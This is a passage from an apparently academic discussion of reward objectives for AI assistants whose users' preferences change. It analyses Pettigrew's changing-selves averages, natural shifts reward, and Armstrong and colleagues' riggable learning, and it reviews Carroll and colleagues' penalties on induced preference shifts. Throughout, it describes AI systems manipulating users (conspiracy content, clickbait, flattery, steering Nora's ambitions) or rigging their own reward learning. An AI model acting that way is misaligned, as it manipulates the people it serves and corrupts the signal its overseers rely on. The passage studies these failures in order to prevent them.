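Two invented cases show what the objective leaves out. Sam is addicted to opioids and turns down his assistant's offer to arrange treatment. The assistant persists until he goes, and a year later he is grateful. Nora wants to study engineering in the evenings, but her assistant tells her day after day that study makes people anxious and that her present job suits her. She lets the application deadline pass, and a year later she is content and grateful too. If the scores for the whole year are the same in both cases, the objective rates the two assistants equally.

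| | Left alone | Influenced by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the original preferences | 10 | −5 |
| Score by the resulting preferences | 0 | 20 |

If Sam and Nora keep their original preferences when left alone, final reward is 20 with influence and 10 without it in both cases, so a system maximising it would influence both of them. Most people would approve of influencing Sam but object to influencing Nora.

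One difference between Sam and Nora is what they wanted beforehand. Sam refused treatment while craving the drug, but he may have wished all along that he could stop, whereas Nora never wished to be rid of her ambition. Sunstein describes a smoker, Ted, who is in Sam's position. Ted wants to quit and can't, until graphic images on cigarette packets put him off, and he is glad. The nudge helps him carry out a plan he already had. Wishes like Ted's seem to be common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a self-control problem.

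The changes also came about differently. Treatment leaves Sam better able to consider what he wants, including whether the treatment was worth it. Nora's assistant repeated only one side of the question to her until her interest faded. She has also lost an option she had not tried, so her contentment resembles the fox's.

Changing these details would change our judgment of the two cases. If Nora had been miserable about her ambition and had asked for help letting it go, the assistant's conversations with her would look more like Sam's treatment. If Sam had never wanted to stop and his assistant had tricked him into a clinic, his gratitude would reassure us less. Final reward would give the same scores, because its formula includes neither the original preferences nor any condition on how the later ones came about. Requiring approval both before and after the change would take the original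 preferences into account, but it would also block treatment for an addict who does not yet want it.

A defender of final reward can answer that the later Nora scores everything that happened, including the persuasion. If she found out what her assistant had done and resented it, she could rate those conversations so low that the total fell below 10, and a system that foresaw this would not try to persuade her. The objective therefore discourages crude manipulation, but it also gives the system a reason to prefer that Nora never finds out, or that she finds out and thinks the persuasion was kind.

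## Averaging over a person's past, present and future preferences

Final reward ignores what Nora wanted before her assistant talked her out of studying, and initial reward would ignore Sam's gratitude for his treatment. An average can count earlier and later preferences. The idea comes from philosophical work on prudence, the virtue of managing one's own life well. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) suggests that when we call someone's whole life prudent, we may mean that they coordinated their desires from every period, including past ones, and satisfied them as well as they could.

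### A person as a collective of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent over a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes a general rule for such decisions, which treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves whose values may differ. The self who faces a decision makes it on behalf of them all, much as the head of an organisation decides for members who disagree.

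Each self has a *local utility* for every possible history of the world, which measures how much that self values the history as a whole. The *global utility* of a history h is a weighted average of the local utilities of the selves who exist in it:

G(h) = α₁U₁(h) + α₂U₂(h) + … + α_nU_n(h)

U_i is the local utility of the self at time i. The weights α_i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If a choice could lead to several histories, the person picks the option with the highest expected global utility.

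The rule averages values but not beliefs. A well-informed present self has already considered the basis for its earlier beliefs, so it can rely on its current ones without wronging anyone. If it used only its current values, the other selves would have a complaint, just as members of an organisation would if their values were ignored.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from a council's conservation department. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, so the conservation job suits her better. But she expects police work to make her value conformity more.

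| | Aneri now | Aneri after joining the police |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being a police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Value of being a conservation officer | 5 | 1 |

If she takes the conservation job, her values stay as they are, so her later self also assigns that life a utility of 5. Suppose she gives no weight to her past selves, a weight of α to her present self and 1 − α to her later self. The global utility of joining the police is then 3α + 10(1 − α), and that of taking the conservation job is 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7 (about 0.71).

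Averaging can go against the present self's preference, even when that self gets most of the weight, if a later self values the alternative highly enough. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), which applies the theory to government nudges, gives the example of someone who assigns a value of 12 to remaining child-free and 8 to becoming a parent. After adopting, they would assign a value of 128 to being a parent. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, adoption scores 38 and remaining child-free scores 12. Remaining child-free would score higher only if the present self got more than 29/30 of the weight.

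The theory limits the weights a person can give their past, present and future selves but doesn't set exact values. Every self should normally get some weight, because the decision is for the whole person, but someone can disregard a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who once valued eating meat and now considers it wrong. A person may owe more weight to future selves whom the decision will affect disproportionately. People are also allowed, but not required, to give more weight to selves they identify with.

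Pettigrew acknowledges that a person's weights are often harder to discover than their values, because people rarely discuss them, and that many people have never settled on any. An AI system that supplied the missing weights itself would be deciding how much Alice's future should matter to her.

### Desires the person no longer has

It is harder to justify counting past desires than future ones, which will at least belong to someone who can enjoy their satisfaction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it, and that he has since lost all interest. It seems odd to say that the old desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

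Parfit used the example against people who say that the timing of a desire makes no difference to its force. If they ask a young man to save for his old age, they should also ask him, once he is old, to write the poems he wanted to write when he was young. Someone who finds the second demand absurd needs to explain why the first isn't. A partial answer is that a person can dismiss an old desire if it rested on a value judgement they now reject, but this doesn't cover desires that simply fade.

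Pettigrew discusses a similar case in which Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician, abruptly loses that desire and wants to study physics instead. On the same day, she receives an invitation to join a band and an offer of a university place. On his account, she may be obliged to give her past self's preferences significant weight if that self made a sacrifice from which she now benefits. Suppose the young Blandine spent her evenings teaching piano and saved the money that will now pay for the physics degree. It is then more plausible that her past self deserves some say, though it isn't obvious that Blandine should repay her by becoming a musician. Gratitude to a person usually means caring about how things go for them, and nothing Blandine does now can make those evenings any better for her past self.

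### Objections to the average

Paul's argument about transformative experiences applies here too, since people would have to assign local utilities to lives they can't yet imagine. Pettigrew treats this as ordinary uncertainty. Each possible state of the world specifies the values the person will have at each time, so someone unsure how parenthood will change them can assign probabilities to the different values they might have as a parent, based on what other parents report.

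Paul thinks a choice made this way raises a problem of authenticity, because it relies on facts about other people instead of the person's own understanding of the life they are choosing. An AI system with data on thousands of parents could do the calculation much better than Pettigrew could. This would answer the complaint about missing numbers but make the authenticity problem more serious, since the person would no longer be weighing the evidence themselves.

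In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin objected to assessing a life by adding up how well it goes at successive times, because people also have desires about the overall shape of their lives. A novelist who gives up years of comfort to write one good book may think the life worthwhile, even if few of its days were pleasant. The objection applies most directly to real-time reward. It applies less to Pettigrew's average, because each self rates an entire history and can take its shape into account. However, the average still combines the ratings of many selves, whereas Griffin thought that a person has to make a single judgement about the life as a whole. That judgement has to be made at some particular time, and the person's selves at different times may disagree about it.

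The weights can change as well as the values. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He likes the idea now, but expects that after retiring he would rather leave the money to his children. Suppose, for illustration, that each self values its preferred use of the money at 10 and the other use at 0, and that the deciding self gets three quarters of the weight.

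| | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Global utility before he retires | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Global utility after he retires | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Without the agreement, Fernando plans to give the money to charity and then doesn't, so averaging has not removed the inconsistency that affects re-planning. An assistant that used Fernando's latest weights would either disregard the coming change or foresee it, and foreseeing it would give the assistant a reason to bind him now. Giving both selves equal weight at both times would avoid the conflict, but the two uses of the money would then tie.

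Pettigrew accepts that weights will often change and replies that a decision-maker need not adopt the weights that others would use. Someone choosing for a group should consider what each member values, but doesn't have to consider how each member would have weighted the others. He also argues in the book that having exploitable preferences doesn't make a person irrational. Even if Fernando isn't irrational, an assistant that reverses its plans can still cost him money. If it commits funds to a charity one year and pays to recover them the next, his earlier and later selves are both worse off than if it had followed either self's preferences throughout.

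Another objection is that present preferences may already include a view about later selves. Suppose Alice's current preferences give one third of their weight to what she will want next year. If her assistant averages her current and later preferences equally, next year's wishes receive two thirds of the weight. Similarly, natural Bob has already considered and rejected influenced Bob's wishes, but averaging still gives them separate weight.

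Someone who shares Pettigrew's view can answer that considering a person's interests is different from giving them a vote, just as a chairman who says he has thought about what the members want has not necessarily consulted them. This answer is convincing for selves who will exist whatever happens, such as Fernando in retirement, but weaker for influenced Bob, who will exist only if the system creates him.

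### Which selves take part

Pettigrew's average includes only the selves who exist in the history under evaluation. If Aneri takes the conservation job, she never becomes a police officer, so the average leaves out the value of 1 that her police officer self would give conservation work. Including that value can change the answer. Suppose her present self gets a weight of 0.75.

| | Police | Conservation |
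|---|---|---|
| Average over the selves in each history | 4.75 | 5 |
| Average over the same two selves for both histories | 4.75 | 4 |

The first calculation is a realised-self average, and the second is a fixed-weight average. To write both in the terms of the DR-MDP, let V_θ(ξ) be the total that preference state θ gives to the whole run:

V_θ(ξ) = R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

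A fixed-weight average gives every preference state in Θ a weight w_θ that the system can't alter:

U_FW(ξ) = Σ_θ w_θ V_θ(ξ)

A realised-self average uses the states that actually occur. With equal weight for each step, it is

U_RS(ξ) = (1/H) × [V_{θ₀}(ξ) + V_{θ₁}(ξ) + … + V_{θ_{H−1}}(ξ)]

Unlike real-time reward, this has every self score the whole course of events, including the steps when the person was in a different state.

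As a worked illustration, suppose Bob starts in his natural state with a horizon of three.

| | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Fixed-weight average, equal weights | Realised-self average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never showing the content | 30 | −300 | −135 | 30 |
| Always showing it | −300 | 300 | 0 | 100 |

The realised-self average favours influence by 100 to 30. If the system always shows the content, Bob is natural for one step and influenced for two, so the average is (−300 + 300 + 300)/3 = 100. If it never does, Bob stays natural and gives the run 30. These match the totals under real-time reward, because the two objectives always agree when the system does the same thing at every step. Letting natural Bob score the whole run doesn't protect him, because the system can outweigh his score by keeping Bob influenced for more steps.

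Under the fixed-weight average, the system can't give either set of preferences more weight by changing Bob. Equal weights still favour constant content, with a score of 0 against −135. Each showing lowers natural Bob's score by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200, so the content is worth showing whenever 110w < 200(1 − w), where w is natural Bob's weight. This holds for any w below 20/31, or about 0.65, whatever the horizon and whichever state Bob starts in.

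A fixed-weight average is in effect a single reward function for the whole run, so, like initial reward, it can still lead the system to change someone as a side effect. The designer also has to choose which states to include in the average. If it includes every state the system could bring about, a more persuasive system will average over more states. Influenced Bob's preferences then count because the system could create him, even if it never does.

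### When all the selves agree

The two averages differ more clearly in the case of the flattering message, which both the subdued and the cheerful self would rather not receive. Comparing three steps of silence with two messages followed by silence illustrates this.

| | Subdued self's total | Cheerful self's total | Realised-self average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence throughout | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Two messages, then silence | 5 | 65 | 45 |

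Silence scores 10 higher than the messages under any fixed-weight average, because both selves rate it 10 higher. The messages score higher under the realised-self average, by 45 to 15, because only subdued selves rate silence, while one subdued self and two cheerful ones rate the messages. Cheerful selves give everything higher scores.

Pettigrew has an example in which the realised-self average seems right to overrule the selves, although doing so looks like a decisive point against it. Someone values becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If they adopt, they will value almost everything less, giving parenthood 12 and the child-free life 8. Every self prefers parenthood, but with three quarters of the weight on the present self, the realised-self average is 99 for parenthood and 120 for the child-free life. Pettigrew thinks this result is correct, because it is better to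 live with a slight regret than to have a life one hardly values.

A fixed-weight average with the same weights would give parenthood 99 and the child-free life 92, so it would recommend adoption. The two cases have the same structure, since in both every self agrees on a ranking while the level of all the scores depends on what happens. Anyone who rejects the flattery and accepts Pettigrew's verdict about the unhappy parent needs to explain the difference. One explanation is that the numbers mean different things. The level of the parent's score matters in itself if 12 represents a miserable life, but the cheerful self's extra 20 points should make no difference if they reflect only a tendency to give high marks. An AI system that learns reward functions from choices can't tell which is the case, because adding 20 to all of a self's scores doesn't change that self's choices.

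Levels also matter if the number of selves varies. Pettigrew notes that making the weights add up to 1 is harmless when every history contains the same number of selves, but may be implausible otherwise, for the same reason as average utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by the average well-being of their members, so it counts adding a person with a good life as a loss if that life is below the average. Likewise, if a patient's extra year would contain selves who rated her whole life slightly lower than her earlier selves did, an assistant maximising the weighted average across selves would have a reason not to prolong her life, even if all the selves in that year were glad to be alive.

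### A reward for staying the same

A realised-self average can also reward a system for preventing preference change. In another example, a person first wants A and would naturally come to want B after one step. Each self scores a step as 1 if the system provides what that self wants and 0 if it doesn't. The system can block the change without penalty.

| What the system does | First self's total | Second self's total | Realised-self average | Real-time reward |
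|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the change and provides A twice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Allows the change and provides A, then B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Allows the change and provides A twice | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the realised-self average, blocking the change scores 2, while allowing it scores at most 1, because each self objects to what the other received. The system can get the maximum score only if the selves never disagree. Under real-time reward, it does equally well whether it blocks or allows the change, because it can give each self what it wants at the time.

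Over a longer run, the penalty depends on when the change happens. If the person comes to want B halfway through a hundred steps, the highest possible average is 50. If they change after the first step, it is 99, and if they never change, it is 100. A system that can't prevent a change of mind therefore has a reason to make it happen sooner.

A fixed-weight average doesn't reward blocking the change, since its score depends only on how often the system provides A or B. But this also means that a change in preference doesn't affect which option scores higher. With more than half the weight on A, the best policy is to provide A at both steps, even to someone who now wants B. With equal weights, all the policies score the same.

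Counting past selves does not solve these problems. They are the only selves a system can't alter, but they protect Bob only if the system's planning horizon is short enough. Suppose Bob spent one step in his natural state before the system arrived, and this earlier self also scores the three steps to come. Constant content then averages (−300 − 300 + 300 + 300)/4 = 0, and inaction still averages 30, so the system leaves him alone. With a horizon of four steps, constant content is again ahead, by 80 to 40. If Bob had spent a hundred steps in his natural state, constant content would overtake inaction at a horizon of 125 steps.

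Including past selves in the average can also make a system keep serving preferences the person no longer has. If we add a past self who wanted A to the example of A and B, blocking the change still scores 2. If the change happens anyway, providing A twice now averages 4/3, compared with 1 for providing A and then B, so the system keeps providing A to someone who wants B.

### Putting the selves on one scale

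All of these averages treat a 10 from one self as equal to a 10 from another. The usual way of measuring utility does not justify this. As Pettigrew describes it, we give a person's worst outcome one number and their best outcome a higher one, then find the gamble between the two that they consider exactly as good as some third outcome. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has 100, and Aneri is indifferent between the conservation job and a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome, the job has a utility of 60. We could equally have used −5 and 5 as the ends of the scale. The method compares outcomes for only one self, so we cannot use it to work out how that self's scale relates to another's.

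A fixed-weight average needs only a common unit of utility between selves, while a realised-self average also needs a common zero. Suppose we can match two selves' units but not their zero points, so that we could add any constant β to the second self's utilities. In a fixed-weight average, that self counts towards every option's score, so adding β changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was. Pettigrew shows that the ranking can change when different options lead to different selves, because β is then added only to the options in which the second self exists.

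The zero-one rule is a simple way to get both. It assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. For example, if we apply it to Bob's rewards for a single step, natural Bob gives inaction 1 and the content 0, and influenced Bob does the reverse.

| | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Realised-self average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never showing the content | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always showing it | 0 | 3 | 2 |

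After rescaling, the realised-self average favours inaction by 3 to 2, because influenced Bob is no longer ten times as easy to please as natural Bob. In a fixed-weight average, rescaling lowers the weight that natural Bob needs from about 0.65 to 0.5. But rescaling doesn't prevent lock-in. If Bob starts out influenced, the realised-self average still keeps him that way. The rewards for A and B already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling doesn't alter them, and blocking the change still wins by 2 to 1.

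The rule also ignores real differences in how much is at stake for each self. It treats a self who mildly prefers tea to coffee as having as much at stake as one who dreads being sent back to prison. Pettigrew rejects the rule and gives the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse horrors. Each new horror becomes the zero point on his scale, which raises the score of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. An assistant scored by this rule could therefore raise the score of Michael's afternoon by describing new forms of torture to him, even though this would not make his afternoon better.

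John Harsanyi proposed that someone who knows two people well can imagine being each of them in turn and say which situation they would prefer. Pettigrew doubts that this works for the changes that matter most, since a person who isn't a parent may be unable to imagine being one. Another proposal looks for outcomes that both selves value equally and uses them to put the selves' preferences on a common scale. Eating chocolate ice cream seems to be such an outcome for Aneri, who may like it as much after joining the police as before. But a full description of that outcome includes whether she is a police officer or a conservation officer at the time, and her view of both jobs has changed.

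Pettigrew's own solution uses comparisons of differences. Suppose Aneri used to give life as a police officer a 4 with chocolate ice cream and a 3 with vanilla. If she judges that her liking for the chocolate version has since risen by as much as the difference between those scores, she must now give it a 5. Two such judgements about different outcomes fix both the zero and the unit of her new scale.

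People can plausibly make some comparisons like these, though a preference about ice cream is a small unit for measuring how much someone cares about a career. The method is less reliable when a system benefits from the results. The later self has to remember how much the earlier self cared, and people who have changed their minds don't always judge their former opinions fairly. If Bob's system could persuade him that he had never much minded conspiracy theories, the comparison would reduce both the measured strength of natural Bob's objections and his share of the votes.

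### Averaging noise and averaging changes of mind

So far, the average has been a compromise between selves who want different things. Statisticians instead average to estimate one fixed quantity from unreliable readings. If Alice's answers scatter randomly around a stable preference, the average of sixteen independent answers has a quarter of the spread of a single answer. Averaging then doesn't override what any of her selves wants, because the answers differ only through random error.

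*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much people's moral judgements vary over short periods. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

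On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They changed their answers less often when nearly every feature favoured one patient than when some features favoured each. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions that were further apart tended to agree less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

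To see how this affects systems that learn from people, Keswani and colleagues divided the participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both than for the 147 who were stable in both. With a language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. In three of the four tests, models trained on one session also became less accurate for the least stable group as the person answered more questions.

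Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was not just random noise, because it was linked to how difficult a person found the comparison and how many features they used. The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it appears, because under the Boltzmann formula a person with a completely fixed preference also switches more often when the options are close. A reward difference of 1.4 produces the less common answer 20 per cent of the time, and a difference of about 2.75 produces it 6 per cent. The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence of change, but the effect is small and could reflect either reconsideration or boredom.

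Some participants in the study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should prefer the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. Their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days, so the results are weak evidence of how often doctors change their minds or how far anyone's values move in ten years.

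Averaging a person's ratings over time discards their order, which a designer may need to distinguish uncertainty from a change of mind. Suppose someone rates the importance of waiting time in six sessions. Ratings of 8, 2, 7, 3, 8 and 2 average 5, and so do the same ratings in the order 8, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 2. The first series might well come from an unsure person whose best estimate is 5. The second seems to come from someone who changed their mind and held a view of 5 only briefly, if at all.

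After a real change of mind, an average can still be a fair compromise if one decision will bind several selves. Fernando's pension agreement is an example, because a single decision has to serve him both when he signs and when he lives with the result. Most of what an assistant does for Alice is different, because it can cook what she wants in March and then what she wants in April. If it averaged the two, her dinners in both months would partly reflect preferences she doesn't hold at the time.

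## Using the preferences a person would have had without the system, or after reflection

A system can raise its score under real-time reward, final reward and the realised-self average by changing a person's preferences. Initial reward holds people to the preferences they started with. Natural shifts reward and privileged reward use preferences that can differ from the initial ones, but the system can't change them.

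### Following the natural course

Natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then under the inaction policy, π_noop. That course may depend on chance, so Carroll and colleagues weight each preference state by its probability:

U_NS(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The probabilities depend only on what would happen if the system did nothing, so the system can't give a set of preferences more weight by causing a person to have them.

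If Bob starts out natural, he would stay natural without the system, so the objective uses his natural preferences to score every step. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and constant conspiracy content scores −300, the same as under initial reward. The objective differs from initial reward when Bob starts out influenced. Without the system, he would recover after one step, so the objective uses his influenced preferences to score the first step and his natural preferences to score the other two.

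| What the system does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing, nothing | −100 | 10 | 10 | −80 |
| content, nothing, nothing | 100 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| content, content, content | 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The best policy under this objective shows Bob the content once and then stops. He recovers one step later than he would have alone, whereas optimizing initial reward would keep him influenced indefinitely. The delay still counts as influence, even though the system can't change the preferences used to score it. At the second step, Bob is still influenced and would rate inaction at −100, but the objective uses the 10 he would have given without the system.

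This mismatch can last. In the clickbait example, if serving news counts as inaction, the reader would have stayed trusting, so the system scores clickbait at 7 and news at 5 at every step. Over four steps, clickbait totals 28 and news 20, so the system keeps serving clickbait. But the actual reader loses trust after the first misleading headline and rates the next three at 0. Similarly, the system still pushes Derek into poetry because he would have stayed ambitious without encouragement.

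Natural shifts reward also assigns no value to helping someone improve on their natural course. Suppose that, without their assistants, Sam would have stayed addicted and Nora would have kept her ambition to study. Natural shifts reward then evaluates every outcome by their original preferences so, unlike final reward, it favours leaving both alone. This protects Nora but leaves Sam addicted. His later gratitude does not count. The objective would favour treatment only if the reward function learned from Sam while he was addicted already favoured it.

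"Natural" preferences can still result from manipulation, because the course of events without the system includes whatever friends, advertisers and other AI systems would have done. If a friend's video would have influenced Bob on Tuesday anyway, the objective scores Tuesday by the preferences he would have had after watching it, and the system does best by showing him similar videos.

### Forbidding influence

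Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, which maximises real-time reward but only among policies that exert no influence:

maximise E_π [U_RT(ξ)] subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The idea is that scoring each moment by the preferences the person holds then is reasonable once the system can't choose what those preferences will be. This works well for the person who first wants A and would naturally come to want B. The system isn't allowed to block the change, so it scores highest by providing A and then B.

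In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, however, the only optimal policy is inaction, because every useful action also changes someone's preferences. If Bob starts out influenced, a single step of content would delay his recovery, so the system has to do nothing, even though Bob rates inaction at −100 while influenced.

The examples are small and designed to involve influence, but the constraint is likely to be at least as severe in practice. The definition of influence has no size threshold, so an assistant that talks to Alice every day could hardly meet this requirement. Even suggesting a new recipe might change what she likes. A route planner that chooses between two equally pleasant roads might come closer to meeting it, but there is little reason to worry about influence from such systems.

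The constraint also applies to influence that people ask for. Sam's assistant could not arrange treatment that would change his preferences, even if he begged for it. If a friend were about to draw natural Bob into conspiracy theories, the system could not give Bob an effective warning.

### Learning what to want while acting

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the person's reward functions. A real system has to learn them, often while acting on what it has learned, and its actions can affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) set out conditions under which an agent can't exploit its influence on what it learns.

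In their model, a history h records every action and observation in a run. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after that history. The average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected learned reward function:

e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The agent's policy π affects which histories are likely. Given the agent's beliefs about its environment, the learned reward function it should expect in advance is

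Σ_h P(h | π) e_ρ(h)

A learning process is *unriggable* if this expression is the same for every policy, at the start and from any later point in the run. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

*Uninfluenceable* learning meets a stronger condition. The right reward function must depend only on the environment μ, which the agent can find out about but not alter. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

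P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function, because a banker's rewards are easier to obtain. In one version, asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

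| | By the banker's reward function | By the doctor's reward function | Function the child adopts | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | 9 | 0 | banker's | 9 |
| Asks the father | 10 | 1 | doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher on both functions. But a child who maximises their score on whichever function they end up with asks the mother, because that scores 9 and asking the father scores 1.

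Final reward can be riggable in the same way, since the system can affect which preferences the person ends up with. At the last step, final reward favours the flattering message, which lowers the total by 5 under both selves' reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice if its reward functions are replaced with certain others and the structure of the learning stays the same.

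Whether the child's question is riggable depends on what the parents might say. If they always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't make "banker" more likely in advance by choosing which parent to ask. The process is then unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent determines the career when the parents disagree.

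Influence of this kind can be serious even when it doesn't change the average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets it if its opponent wins. Either way, the goal is a win for white with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

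### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy π̄ and tells the agent to use the reward function it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π̄, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own reward function and put that in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging a message, because the forgery is not evidence of what the person would have written.

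They tested the repair in a small grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's, and it lost 0.1 per move. It learned which function applied by walking to the mother or the father, who was nearer. The repaired agent's default policy was to visit the mother. The scores below use the reward function the mother would name.

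| What the agent believes | Original agent | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | asks the father and follows his advice: 2.45 on average | asks the mother and follows her advice: 5.0 on average |

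In the first row, the original agent wastes moves getting an answer it already knows, because only the actual answer changes its reward function. In the second, it avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the doctor's reward function, which yields less reward. Both results show a real defect. The third row is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose to treat the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's, the original agent would have done better than the one that visited the mother.

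Natural shifts reward applies the same repair to changing preferences, with inaction as the default. It therefore depends on the default in the same way, and the repair doesn't show that the default leads to preferences worth serving. The repair also makes the system less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Alice might reasonably want to correct her assistant's idea of what she values. An uninfluenceable assistant could take her correction as evidence of what she would have wanted under the default policy, but she could not set a new standard simply by asking.

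### Penalties on induced shifts

To use a person's natural preferences, a system must first estimate them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), published two years before they introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed using the records a platform already keeps to learn how preferences change, then using the estimates to train a recommender.

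Their model uses a user's past recommendations and choices to predict a range of possible preferences for the next step. A choice model, which the researchers assume they know, converts these preferences into the probability that the user will pick each item. Training adjusts the predictions to fit users' actual choices. To assess a new recommender, the researchers simulate, step by step, what it would show, what the user would pick and how the user's preferences would then change.

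For natural preferences, they would ideally use those of a person who could consider all available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody has data on such people, so they substituted the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that chooses at random. Their training objective adds three measures of engagement:

engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

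The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalty for moving people away from the initial and natural preferences. In the terms used here, the objective is a weighted sum of real-time, initial and natural shifts reward. It discourages influence but doesn't forbid it. With all three weights equal, the system would not influence natural Bob. But if influenced Bob rated the content at 300 instead of 100, each later step of content would add 300 − 100 − 100 = 100, compared with 30 for inaction. Over enough steps, the system would influence him despite the penalty.

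The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could see. Preferences were points on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 and 270 degrees behaved more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving people there. Users also drifted towards preferences that the available content would satisfy more easily. The researchers collected 10,000 interaction records, each ten steps long, and used 7,500 of them for training.

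They first trained recommenders on the simulated users directly and measured total engagement over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
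| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users strongly towards one region of the circle. Its recommendations had negative value when judged by users' initial or natural preferences. With the penalty, it kept users' preferences much closer to both, and engagement fell by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The sum in the last row is high partly because the penalty trained the recommender to maximise it.

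In a harder test, the researchers trained recommenders only on the learned model of users. When they tested them on the true simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. The learned model also ranked the two correctly. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, so a designer relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

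These results show that the method can work in a simulation suited to it. The researchers designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would gain from manipulation, and they supplied the choice model. Estimates stayed fairly accurate when that model was somewhat wrong, but real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and estimating them might require far more varied data. The random recommender is also an imperfect reference, because in the simulation it moved users too, in roughly the opposite direction from the unpenalised systems, and the method doesn't show that this left them better off. The method also penalises any good influence that takes people away from both the initial and the random course.

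### Planning as if preferences were out of reach

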